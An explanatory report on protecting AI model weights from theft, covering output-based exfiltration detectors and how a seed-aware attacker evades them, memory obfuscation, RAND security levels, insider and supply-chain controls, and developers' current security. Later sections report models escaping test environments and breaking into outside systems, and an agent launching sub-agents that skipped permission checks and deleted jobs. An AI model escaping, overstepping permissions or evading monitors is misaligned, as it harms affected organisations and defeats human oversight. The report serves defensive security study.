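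Haiku could make much of that improvement without Opus. When it answered its own questions, it recovered 29 per cent of the algebra problems, against 28 per cent with Opus's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it recovered 6.5 per cent with its own answers and 7.9 per cent with Opus's. Opus was also given the correct solutions, which it would not have with a real customer. Ordinary compression looks more useful for now. Asking a model to rewrite its answer briefly and then compressing the text reduced the answer to about 3 per cent of its original size.

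### Checking that answers are genuine

A developer can also look for hidden data in the answers. Karvonen's filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but a careful attacker can choose words that all look natural. A stricter check is to work out exactly what the model should have written and compare that with the answer.

Data hidden in a model's answers can be detected because the randomness in those answers is repeatable. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should produce the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) propose logging all three and having a separate, trusted server check a random sample of answers by generating them again. If an attacker has swapped tokens to carry data, some of the answers won't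 match.

Uncompromised servers also produce mismatches. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total and change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. An attacker can hide data in these choices. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most an attacker could hide this way was less than 0.5 per cent of what the answers could otherwise carry. At that rate, with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Sixteenfold compression would cut that to about 12 days.

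False alarms are a problem at this scale. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. If mistakes are independent, a per-token rate of 0.01 per cent would flag about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers, and a rate of 1 per cent would flag nearly all of them.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the 2025 method with an alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm missed every attack by someone who did not know the seed, and went off for at least 98 per cent of honest streams of answers. The test was harsh because the 2025 paper had left open how to combine results from many tokens.

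Their own method accumulates evidence across answers. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different degree of mismatch, and raises the alarm at 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1 per cent, provided that prompts and servers stay like those used to set *q*.

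This method caught every attack by someone who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could better evade detection by using only the closest ties. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor failed to catch this attacker within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, sending two terabytes would take more than 500 trillion tokens, or about 33 trillion after sixteenfold compression. But sending a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens.

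### Hiding the layout of the weights in memory

Checks on a model's output don't help if someone reads the weights directly from the memory of the chips that run it. In a shared data centre, a neighbouring customer's machine might reach that memory, or someone might tap the connection between a server's main processor and its AI chips. Standard software stores the weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes the stolen data easy to use.

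CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, scatters these blocks around the memory, loads the model's layers in random order, and fills the connection with dummy traffic. The software running the model keeps a map of where everything is. In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in answering, though the dummy traffic added about a second of loading time per gigabyte. It also raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

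Without CloakLM, Jain and colleagues could reassemble 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time. However, their simulated attacker only tried different orders of the pieces. A real attacker might find a better way to match them, and a state with the copy on its own machines could work for much longer than eight hours. An attacker who takes over the serving software can also read the map of how the pieces fit together. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder, and they offer CloakLM as a complement to confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a machine's operator from reading the data.

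### What egress limits do not stop

An egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. The two-terabyte model, compressed sixteenfold, would take up 125 gigabytes and fit on a memory card. Greenblatt still thinks that forcing thieves to use physical methods would help a lot.

Compromised hardware can get around a limit on outgoing traffic. A tampered network card might send data by a path the limit doesn't cover, and a tampered counting device might report too little traffic. Greenblatt suggests sending all outside traffic through one very simple device without an operating system, since it would have fewer flaws to exploit. This does not protect the machines behind it from tampering before delivery.

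An egress limit also doesn't stop an insider who can change it. An engineer might raise the limit or add an exception for what looks like a routine transfer of a model to another data centre. Anthropic had introduced preliminary egress limits by May 2025, but said in its security report that month that it was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. The standard it was applying also excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights.

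An attacker who cannot copy the weights out of the data centre may still be able to run the model there without monitoring. Greenblatt thinks this is probably much less harmful than theft of the weights.

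## What does protection require at each level?

An egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive, and an engineer with the authority to raise the limit can get around it. Those threats need other defences, and how many a developer needs depends on which attackers it wants to stop. A developer can state that choice using RAND's five security levels, each defined as the security a system needs against the attacker class of the same number.

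| Level | Attackers it should stop | An illustrative attack that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | A hobbyist tries passwords from an old data leak |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | A hired hacker spends two weeks sending staff deceptive messages |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A researcher tries to copy weights to a personal drive |
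| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | An intelligence agency uses an unknown software flaw and a front company that supplies the developer |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A state spends years placing an employee and tampering with chips before delivery |

*AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes US standards against tampering with models, counts many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups among the attackers at SL4. Each class of attacker can do everything that the classes below it can, so each level has to include the protection of the levels below. Strong defences in one area also don't make up for weak ones in another. A company with a fortified data centre and careless hiring may have SL5 protection against burglars but still be vulnerable to a spy who applies for a job.

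SL5, the highest level, comes with a weaker assurance than the levels below it. RAND says the lower levels can "likely" stop the attackers they are designed for. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 only as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states.

RAND used its experts' scores for the 38 routes to the weights to decide what belongs at each level. It put each protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the route that the measure blocks. If only OC4 and OC5 attackers could manage a certain kind of wiretap, for example, defences against it would first appear at SL4. RAND then adjusted the results in several rounds with experts, partly so that some defences would overlap in case one failed.

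SL1 is the security an average technology company already has. The jump from SL2 to SL3 is the first big one, because at SL3 a developer has to start defending against its own staff. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that SL2 would not stop insiders or crime syndicates.

### RAND's standard for SL3

Defining a security level by the attackers it must stop gives a security team a goal but not the steps to reach it. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) provides those steps for SL3 as 262 controls. A control is a single requirement, such as keeping a list of everyone who may open a certain file.

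RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Many entries have blanks for an organisation to fill in. One, for instance, requires two people to approve certain actions, which the organisation specifies. Companies that work for the US government and their auditors often know the catalogue already. NIST also keeps it up to date, and devoted a recent revision to making software updates and patches more secure.

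The 262 controls cover 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. That number is about what one would expect, because RAND listed 38 routes in its 2024 report and judged eight of them likely infeasible for anyone weaker than a state. This leaves 30 for a standard aimed at organised criminals and insiders.

RAND designed the controls so that a company could phase them in over six to twelve months. Nobody has had time to test that estimate, since a company that began on the day of publication would finish in February 2027 at the earliest.

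### Fewer copies, and fewer people who can reach them

Developers make many copies of a model. During a long training run, software regularly saves checkpoints, snapshots of the weights that let training resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and that existing data-centre standards include too little guidance on protecting them. Staff may make further copies for experiments. Thiergart (2025), a leader of the group behind the SL5 standard, said in the talk *Security* that some developers still had weights on researchers' own machines and laptops in May 2025.

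A thief needs only the worst-protected copy. Keeping only a few copies, on central, closely watched systems, and deleting the rest blocks the route that RAND calls "additional (less secure) copies". Every other control also takes less work, because the developer has fewer places to apply it. Encrypting each stored copy means someone who steals a drive also has to steal the key.

Cutting the number of people with access reduces the number who can steal the weights, and also the number whom a spy can bribe or whose passwords a hacker can use. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of becoming the way in. With 500 such people, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

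1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or 39 per cent. With 50 people it is about 5 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the benefit of a shorter list is real at any small rate. RAND recommends tying access to a person's role, so that someone who moves to another team loses it.

### Two-person approval, from the threat to the evidence

Some people still need powerful access, such as an engineer who moves models between data centres. A foreign agent might bribe this engineer, or a hacker might take over their account. Limiting access to a short list of authorised people wouldn't stop either attack, because the engineer is on the list.

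Control AC-3(2) in the NIST catalogue, "dual authorization", requires two authorised people to approve certain commands before they run. Each organisation decides which commands need this approval. In the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys, and require at least one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. A sensible developer would also require dual authorization for changes to the egress limit.

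Approval software can enforce the rule, but whoever administers that software might be able to switch it off. A stronger method is to split the key that decrypts the weights between two people. For example, if the key is the binary number 1011, the system could give Ana a random number, 0110, and give Ben 1101. The key has a 1 where their digits differ and a 0 where they match, so together they can rebuild it. Ana can't learn anything about the key from her number alone, because it is compatible with every possible key, and the same is true for Ben. Real keys are usually 128 or 256 binary digits long. Ana and Ben's numbers have to be combined inside protected hardware, or an attacker could steal the whole key from the machine that rebuilds it.

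An auditor would need to test the two-person approval control, not just read the written policy. The auditor would first check that the list of commands requiring approval is complete, because a backup system that can read the weights without approval makes the control pointless. The auditor would then compare the storage system's log, which records every time someone copied or moved the weights, with the approval records. Each log entry should match two earlier approvals by different people, and any transfer without them counts as a failure. The auditor would also ask someone to attempt a transfer with only one person's approval, and confirm that the system blocks it and raises an alarm.

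The hardest thing to check is whether the second person actually reviews each request. Someone who approves forty requests a day and has never refused one adds little protection. The two people can also conspire, so NIST suggests rotating the duty.

Records are useful only if they are kept long enough. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* suggests keeping video and entry logs for data centres for 90 days. At Google, Linwei Ding's first uploads went unnoticed for about nineteen months, so a developer worried about patient insiders would need to keep its access records for years.

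Who checks compliance also matters. In procedures for a related set of requirements, NIST allows assessment by the organization itself, by an independent outsider, or under government sponsorship. The SL5 standard lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

### Letting people use a model without giving them the file

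Most employees who work with a model need its answers but not direct access to its weights. A hardened interface gives them a small set of operations, such as sending a prompt or starting an approved training job, with no command for copying the weights. This blocks the easiest way for an insider, or a hacker with an insider's password, to steal them. It also limits the damage from a prompt that tricks the surrounding software into running an attacker's code.

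The SL5 standard only lets code run next to the weights if it has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and it bans interactive programming sessions there. These rules hinder researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they need direct access to the weights and are used to trying an idea, looking at the result and changing the code within minutes.

A hardened interface still leaves the weights readable in the memory of the machine that runs the model, where an administrator or an intruder with the same powers could copy them. Confidential computing addresses this. Its steps are roughly as follows:

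1. The developer sends the weights to the machine in encrypted form.
2. As the protected hardware starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. This check is called attestation.
4. If both are right, the server releases the decryption key, and the hardware decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read.

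A paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs describes two ways to use confidential computing with AI chips. The chip can have the protection built in, or a protected area of the computer's main processor can extend to a chip without it. In interviews and a workshop held by Gekker and colleagues, more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security.

 

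Current products fall short of what SL5 needs. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor for part of their protection, and makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. An attacker might also run approved operations in an unapproved order to leak the weights a little at a time. In one research design, the chip checks the order of operations as well as each operation.

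### Hardware modules that hold the weights

A more radical idea is a device that can run a model but has no way to output the weights. Banks already protect encryption keys this way, with hardware security modules that sign or decrypt messages on request. The key stays inside the module, and many modules erase it if someone opens the case. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a tamper-proof "secure weight module" eighth in importance.

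Such a module would accept encrypted weights and prompts and return only answers. Confidential computing adds a protected mode to a general-purpose chip, so its security depends on a lot of software and on correct settings. A module built for one job could leave out most of that software and those settings. It would be especially useful against someone with physical access, such as a technician who removes a server from its rack.

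Scale makes such a module difficult to build. An encryption key takes up a few dozen bytes, while the weights of a frontier model can take up more than a terabyte and have to be spread over several chips that exchange data constantly. The module would have to protect all of those chips and the connections between them, without slowing them much or trapping their heat. It also suits a finished model better than one in training, because training keeps changing the weights. The module is still a proposal, and developers can't plan on having it soon.

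### Staff, suppliers and outside testers

An insider programme tries to spot people who might steal weights, whether by choice or under coercion. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five tiers by how close they bring someone to the weights. Everyone fills in a detailed background questionnaire modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and people in the top two tiers are also interviewed. The company repeats the checks every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. From the third tier up, staff must report foreign contacts.

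The programme continues after hiring. A team from the security, personnel and legal departments looks for warning signs and can suspend someone's access. NIST says these signs can include long-running conflicts with colleagues. This monitoring is intrusive, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit it. The programme should also protect employees. Nevo wants staff to have a clear way to contact the government when someone threatens them, since a person facing blackmail may otherwise see no choice but to cooperate.

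Private vetting is limited because companies can't search intelligence files. Thiergart argued in 2025 that US government clearances were too slow for the industry, which also employs many people who are not US citizens. A June 2026 presidential memorandum listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways for agencies to support AI companies, according to the online journal Just Security. That may help, but the SL5 standard leaves open whether any private scheme is good enough.

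Supply-chain checks deal with equipment and software that arrive already compromised. Under the SL5 standard, a developer tests a sample of its AI chips before accepting them, for example to check that they reject unsigned software, and inspects critical parts with methods such as X-rays. On each link between buildings, it places two encryption devices in series. They come from different manufacturers because two devices from the same maker would probably share a flaw. If each device had a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker knows, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both did would be 0.25 per cent.

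Training data is also part of the supply chain, and someone can plant harmful examples in it. The SL5 standard requires holding all outside data in a separate area for screening. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Outside attack tests show whether the other controls work, though they block nothing themselves. In the Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic, for example, AI agents found a way in that the firm's human testers had missed. Commercial testers can't imitate everything a state can do, so Nevo wants the National Security Agency, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter. The agencies would use unknown software flaws, break-ins and insiders' passwords, and developers would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. In work by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked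 specifications for top-tier testing second for cost-effectiveness, although some of the authors work for a company that sells such tests.

### Buildings and isolated networks

A developer defending against states has to assume that someone will try to enter the building or listen from outside. The SL5 standard is partly based on the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, and wireless devices must stay outside. People enter through a small chamber whose second door opens only after the first has closed, which keeps a stranger from slipping in behind an employee. At least two authorised people must be inside at all times.

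Computers also give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. For racks that hold protected models, Thiergart and colleagues call for shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

Isolation from outside networks, known as an air gap, removes the route that most hackers rely on. The SL5 standard describes an isolated company network with even more isolated "weight enclaves" inside it. Only systems that need the weights go in an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Malicious software has crossed air gaps on USB devices, so isolated networks still need the checks on people and equipment.

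A developer can relax complete isolation with a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source and the other has only a light sensor. A diode pointing inwards lets the developer bring in prompts or updates without opening a way out. The model's answers need a separate outward link, where the developer can concentrate its monitoring.

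### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) with security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. It published a preliminary draft in March 2026. The web edition, updated on June 4, contains 43 controls in 10 families.

The SL5 draft has 43 controls, compared with 262 for SL3, because it is deliberately incomplete. It covers only what a developer has to start years in advance. The full standard would add most of the controls from existing high-security government rules.

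The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A primary use case for the task force is a developer close to fully automating AI research. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and a model that can do such work would be an obvious target for a state.

A developer can tighten its password rules in an afternoon, but three things take much longer:

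- **Buildings.** Radio shielding and continuous walls have to be part of the original construction, and a company that has already filled a hall with servers can't easily add them.
- **Chips.** Designers have to include security features before they send a chip's final design to the factory. A developer that asks for them once the chip is on sale will wait years for the next design.
- **Workforce.** The company needs to vet enough people to staff a site where nobody works alone, and has to set up the monitoring and the legal basis for it first.

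SL5 would also change how developers train models. Each weight enclave has to be in a single building, and enclaves may not connect to each other over a network. If data exceeds the egress limit, staff have to carry it on encrypted drives. These rules would make it very hard to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging updates by drive once a day, but call it speculative.

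The public can't reach any system on the network, so the draft standard suits a model that a company uses internally rather than one it sells online. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

### Why research secrets are harder to guard

The measures above work best for an asset that a company can lock in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that algorithmic insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, often all at once. They are also small, and a ten-page description of a training method might take up 30 kilobytes. An egress limit of 32 kilobits per second, slow enough to delay the theft of a compressed two-terabyte model for a year, would let that description out in under eight seconds.

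The value of these secrets is easy to underestimate. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Over a year that is a factor of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8,

so a rival who got a year's worth of such improvements could do nearly three times as much with the same chips.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes by which insights can leak, and define five insight security levels to match RAND's attacker classes. Their experts thought exploiting human weaknesses was highly feasible for every class, even amateurs. An employee who says too much at a conference may not realize they have leaked anything, and a firewall can't detect it.

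The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. An engineer working on data might never learn how another team changed the network's design. At the third level, a company also labels information by sensitivity, separates its internal networks and runs an insider-threat programme. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers could probably start on this now. At the two highest levels, they expect companies to restrict remote work, travel and communication, and possibly to need government help.

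Compartments hinder research in a way that a locked server doesn't, because researchers get ideas from each other. A company that stops them from talking may lose more progress than a spy would have taken. Thiergart called the cost of extreme compartmentalisation "prohibitive". A developer can choose different levels of protection for its weights and its insights, but guarding the insights requires guarding the weights too, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

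### Can any system stop a determined state?

Past breaches give reason to doubt that developers can keep out the most capable states. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. It also assumes that leading states have methods that no outside expert knows about, so developers can't test their defences against those methods. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both fully use frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

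RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that developers can already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The facilities it describes use strict internal divisions, data diodes and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

These two positions are closer than they look, because Nevo's claim is about facilities that can *fully* use frontier AI. RAND's design sacrifices much of that usefulness by having few connections, fixed software and very few people allowed inside, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Google and the intelligence agencies had to protect thousands of people doing varied work on connected systems. A facility used only to answer prompts has far fewer ways to fail. RAND's argument is plausible, but the facility is still a design,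 and RAND recommends detailed engineering and a prototype as the next step. Nobody can know how well it would resist attack until people with a state's skills have tried to break into a working version.

The dispute leaves open what a developer should do if perfect security is impossible. A state does not need certainty to attempt a theft, but it does have to think the attempt worthwhile. In a simple model, it goes ahead if

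*p* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the model is worth to it, and *C* is the cost of trying. Suppose the model is worth $3 billion. If an attempt costs $100 million, the state should try even at odds of 1 in 25. If better defences raise the cost to $1 billion, it needs a better than one-in-three chance. A defence that leaves a state with a 10 per cent chance is hardly theft-proof, but in the second case it would be enough to make the attempt a bad investment.

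Delay lowers *V*, since a model that takes six months to extract may be out of date when it arrives. The chance of detection lowers *p* if the defender can interrupt the theft. It can also raise *C*, because a state that gets caught may face sanctions or lose agents and software flaws it wanted for other operations, but that depends on whether governments are willing to respond. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI as the top priority, ahead of any technical measure.

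This reasoning works less well for the most valuable models. If a state believes that a model could decide a war or give it a lasting lead in AI, *V* may be so large that no realistic cost would deter it, and the defences must be able to stop the attack. Detection is also harder in AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may not cope with the volume of data, and that a company may hesitate to shut down an expensive cluster over a suspicious signal. Detecting a theft after the whole file has left can help investigators, but it doesn't recover the weights.

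## How well protected are the leading developers?

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its questions. In ProtoThema's summary of the Financial Times report, Anthropic called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security, without confirming or denying the rating.

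If the rating is right, both companies can probably stop a hired hacker and might stop a criminal gang, but they should not expect to stop a capable intelligence service. The rating describes their defences and is not evidence that anyone has stolen a model.

"Just below SL3" is also imprecise, since a company could miss the level because of one serious gap or fifty small ones. Even a company that started implementing RAND's detailed SL3 controls when they came out in August 2026 would probably not have finished by December.

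Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, says the two companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that SL3 is itself well below what it takes to stop a country like China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks AI companies could do much more and that the government should make them. Rosen wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

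*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from earlier in 2026, had already put frontier companies at roughly SL3. It also cited a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology.

### What Anthropic admits

Anthropic's own account of its security fits the reported rating fairly well. Since May 2025 the company has protected its most capable models with a set of measures called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name, and Anthropic chose which attackers it covers.

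In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its ASL-3 standard covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. It also says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard needed against those last two groups. This account comes from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that reviews the report from a security specialist's point of view.

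Anthropic's standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. SL3 does cover a researcher with approved access who decides to steal a model, so Anthropic could meet its own standard in full and still fall short of SL3.

The August report lists ten controls on access to the weights, including egress limits, two-person approval, hardware security keys, and a rule that staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, and the public version doesn't identify which six, so readers can't tell, for example, whether the egress limits still have the exceptions that Anthropic said it was reducing in May 2025.

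Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as Anthropic makes it harder to imitate its models or use them without safeguards, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

One incident in the report exposed a monitoring gap that a dishonest employee could exploit. Anthropic was not logging the AI use of an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletion. It believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls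 that would probably have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

Before these admissions, Anthropic had said in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant safety risks at that model's level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. By August it had such a model, an internal one called "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than anything it sold. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for publishing so much but objected that it was protecting Model 2 with ASL-3 measures when theft of the model would be "extremely bad".

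### What the developers have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. On security, the two differ a good deal:

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
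| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Replace a company's whole research staff, or greatly speed up AI progress | Ambitious security research, and central records of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls that bind every insider up to the chief executive |

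Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the recommendations in the right-hand column, but it has promised to follow them in some cases where it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too. It announced in April 2026 that it had launched the security research projects, though a promise to research better defences is weaker than a promise to have them by a deadline.

Even the security level that Anthropic recommends may be too low. It recommends SL4 for models that could replace a whole research staff, but the SL5 Task Force intended its higher standard for roughly the same situation.

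OpenAI's most recent publicly reported changes came after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In August, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had described a two-week pause in training and additional security controls. According to Fortune (2026), new monitoring tools are designed to alert OpenAI's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, and to pause the activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. These tools address escaping models rather than human intruders, but they could help against a thief who uses a compromised AI agent to reach the weights.

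Google DeepMind is missing from the reported ratings, although Anthropic's remark about "no frontier developer" implicitly includes it. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it has published a safety policy that sets out which model capabilities call for stronger measures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine developers' policies and provisions on weight security in 11. Such promises are therefore common, but the comparison doesn't show how well any company keeps them.

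### What outsiders cannot check

Most of the public evidence comes from the companies or from people who speak anonymously. Developers have good reason to be secretive, since a full list of their weaknesses would help a thief. But secrecy also protects a company that has done less than it claims, and outsiders can't easily tell such a company from one that is withholding details for security.

After Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked for details. His office said in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including whether it could now say that these three incidents were the only ones. Casar also asked which of Anthropic's internal systems a compromised model could reach.

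Inspectors with inside access can do better. A METR employee spent three weeks early in 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Anthropic and then OpenAI have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says that neither company is giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have intellectual property to hide. This problem will persist as security improves, because a company that cuts the number of people who can see its secrets will find it harder to justify adding an inspector.

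### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by companies such as Amazon and Google, some of which also build competing models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this arrangement violates Anthropic's own policy.

The argument is based on version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect in May 2025. In it, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights, and listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers. Habryka reads this as including teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. People at these companies have physical access to the servers, which have to decrypt the weights to use them. If a senior executive wanted a copy, staff could tamper with the hardware and read the weights from memory. Confidential computing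 doesn't yet reliably prevent such attacks.

Anthropic staff replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it runs its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. They said these protections are meant to stop provider employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and that the company is well protected against them. The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, who include anyone at the provider with authorised access to the weights.

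That exclusion was new. Version 2.1 had ruled out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's change log, version 2.2 amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and anyone working under pressure from a state.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy described insiders as "internal employees", and few readers would guess this could include an executive at Amazon. Anthropic's reading may still describe a reasonable level of security. If each provider has authorised only a handful of people and records what they do, the excluded group is small. Habryka thought it might number in the hundreds, or perhaps only the tens. Anthropic knows the figure but says it can't discuss specific partnerships.

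The two sides also disagree about motive. One objection to Habryka was that a company like Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain. Habryka agreed that a theft looked like a poor bet at the time but thought that this could change within months. Suppose that having the best model would add 30 per cent to a cloud company's market value, and that stolen weights would raise its chance of having it by ten percentage points. The expected gain is

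0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03,

or 3 per cent of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught were 10 per cent, the theft would pay unless exposure cost the company more than 30 per cent of its value. There is no public evidence that any cloud provider has tried it.

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, but it is still unclear whether a cloud provider's staff are in scope. The August risk report still includes corporate espionage and excludes sophisticated insiders, so the answer depends on which group those staff belong to.

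### The six-week training delay

At the end of November, Anthropic took its largest recent step on security by moving the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to build safely, and lists the voluntary steps Anthropic has started taking. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying the delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

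Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes the work Anthropic intends to do during the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. It has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic insights. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write.

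Replacing outside software closes off some of the supply-chain routes on RAND's list, since an attacker can no longer reach Anthropic by tampering with a supplier's updates to that software. But the new code will have faults of its own, and fewer people will be looking for them than in widely used software. The security gain will depend on how carefully Anthropic checks the code Claude writes.

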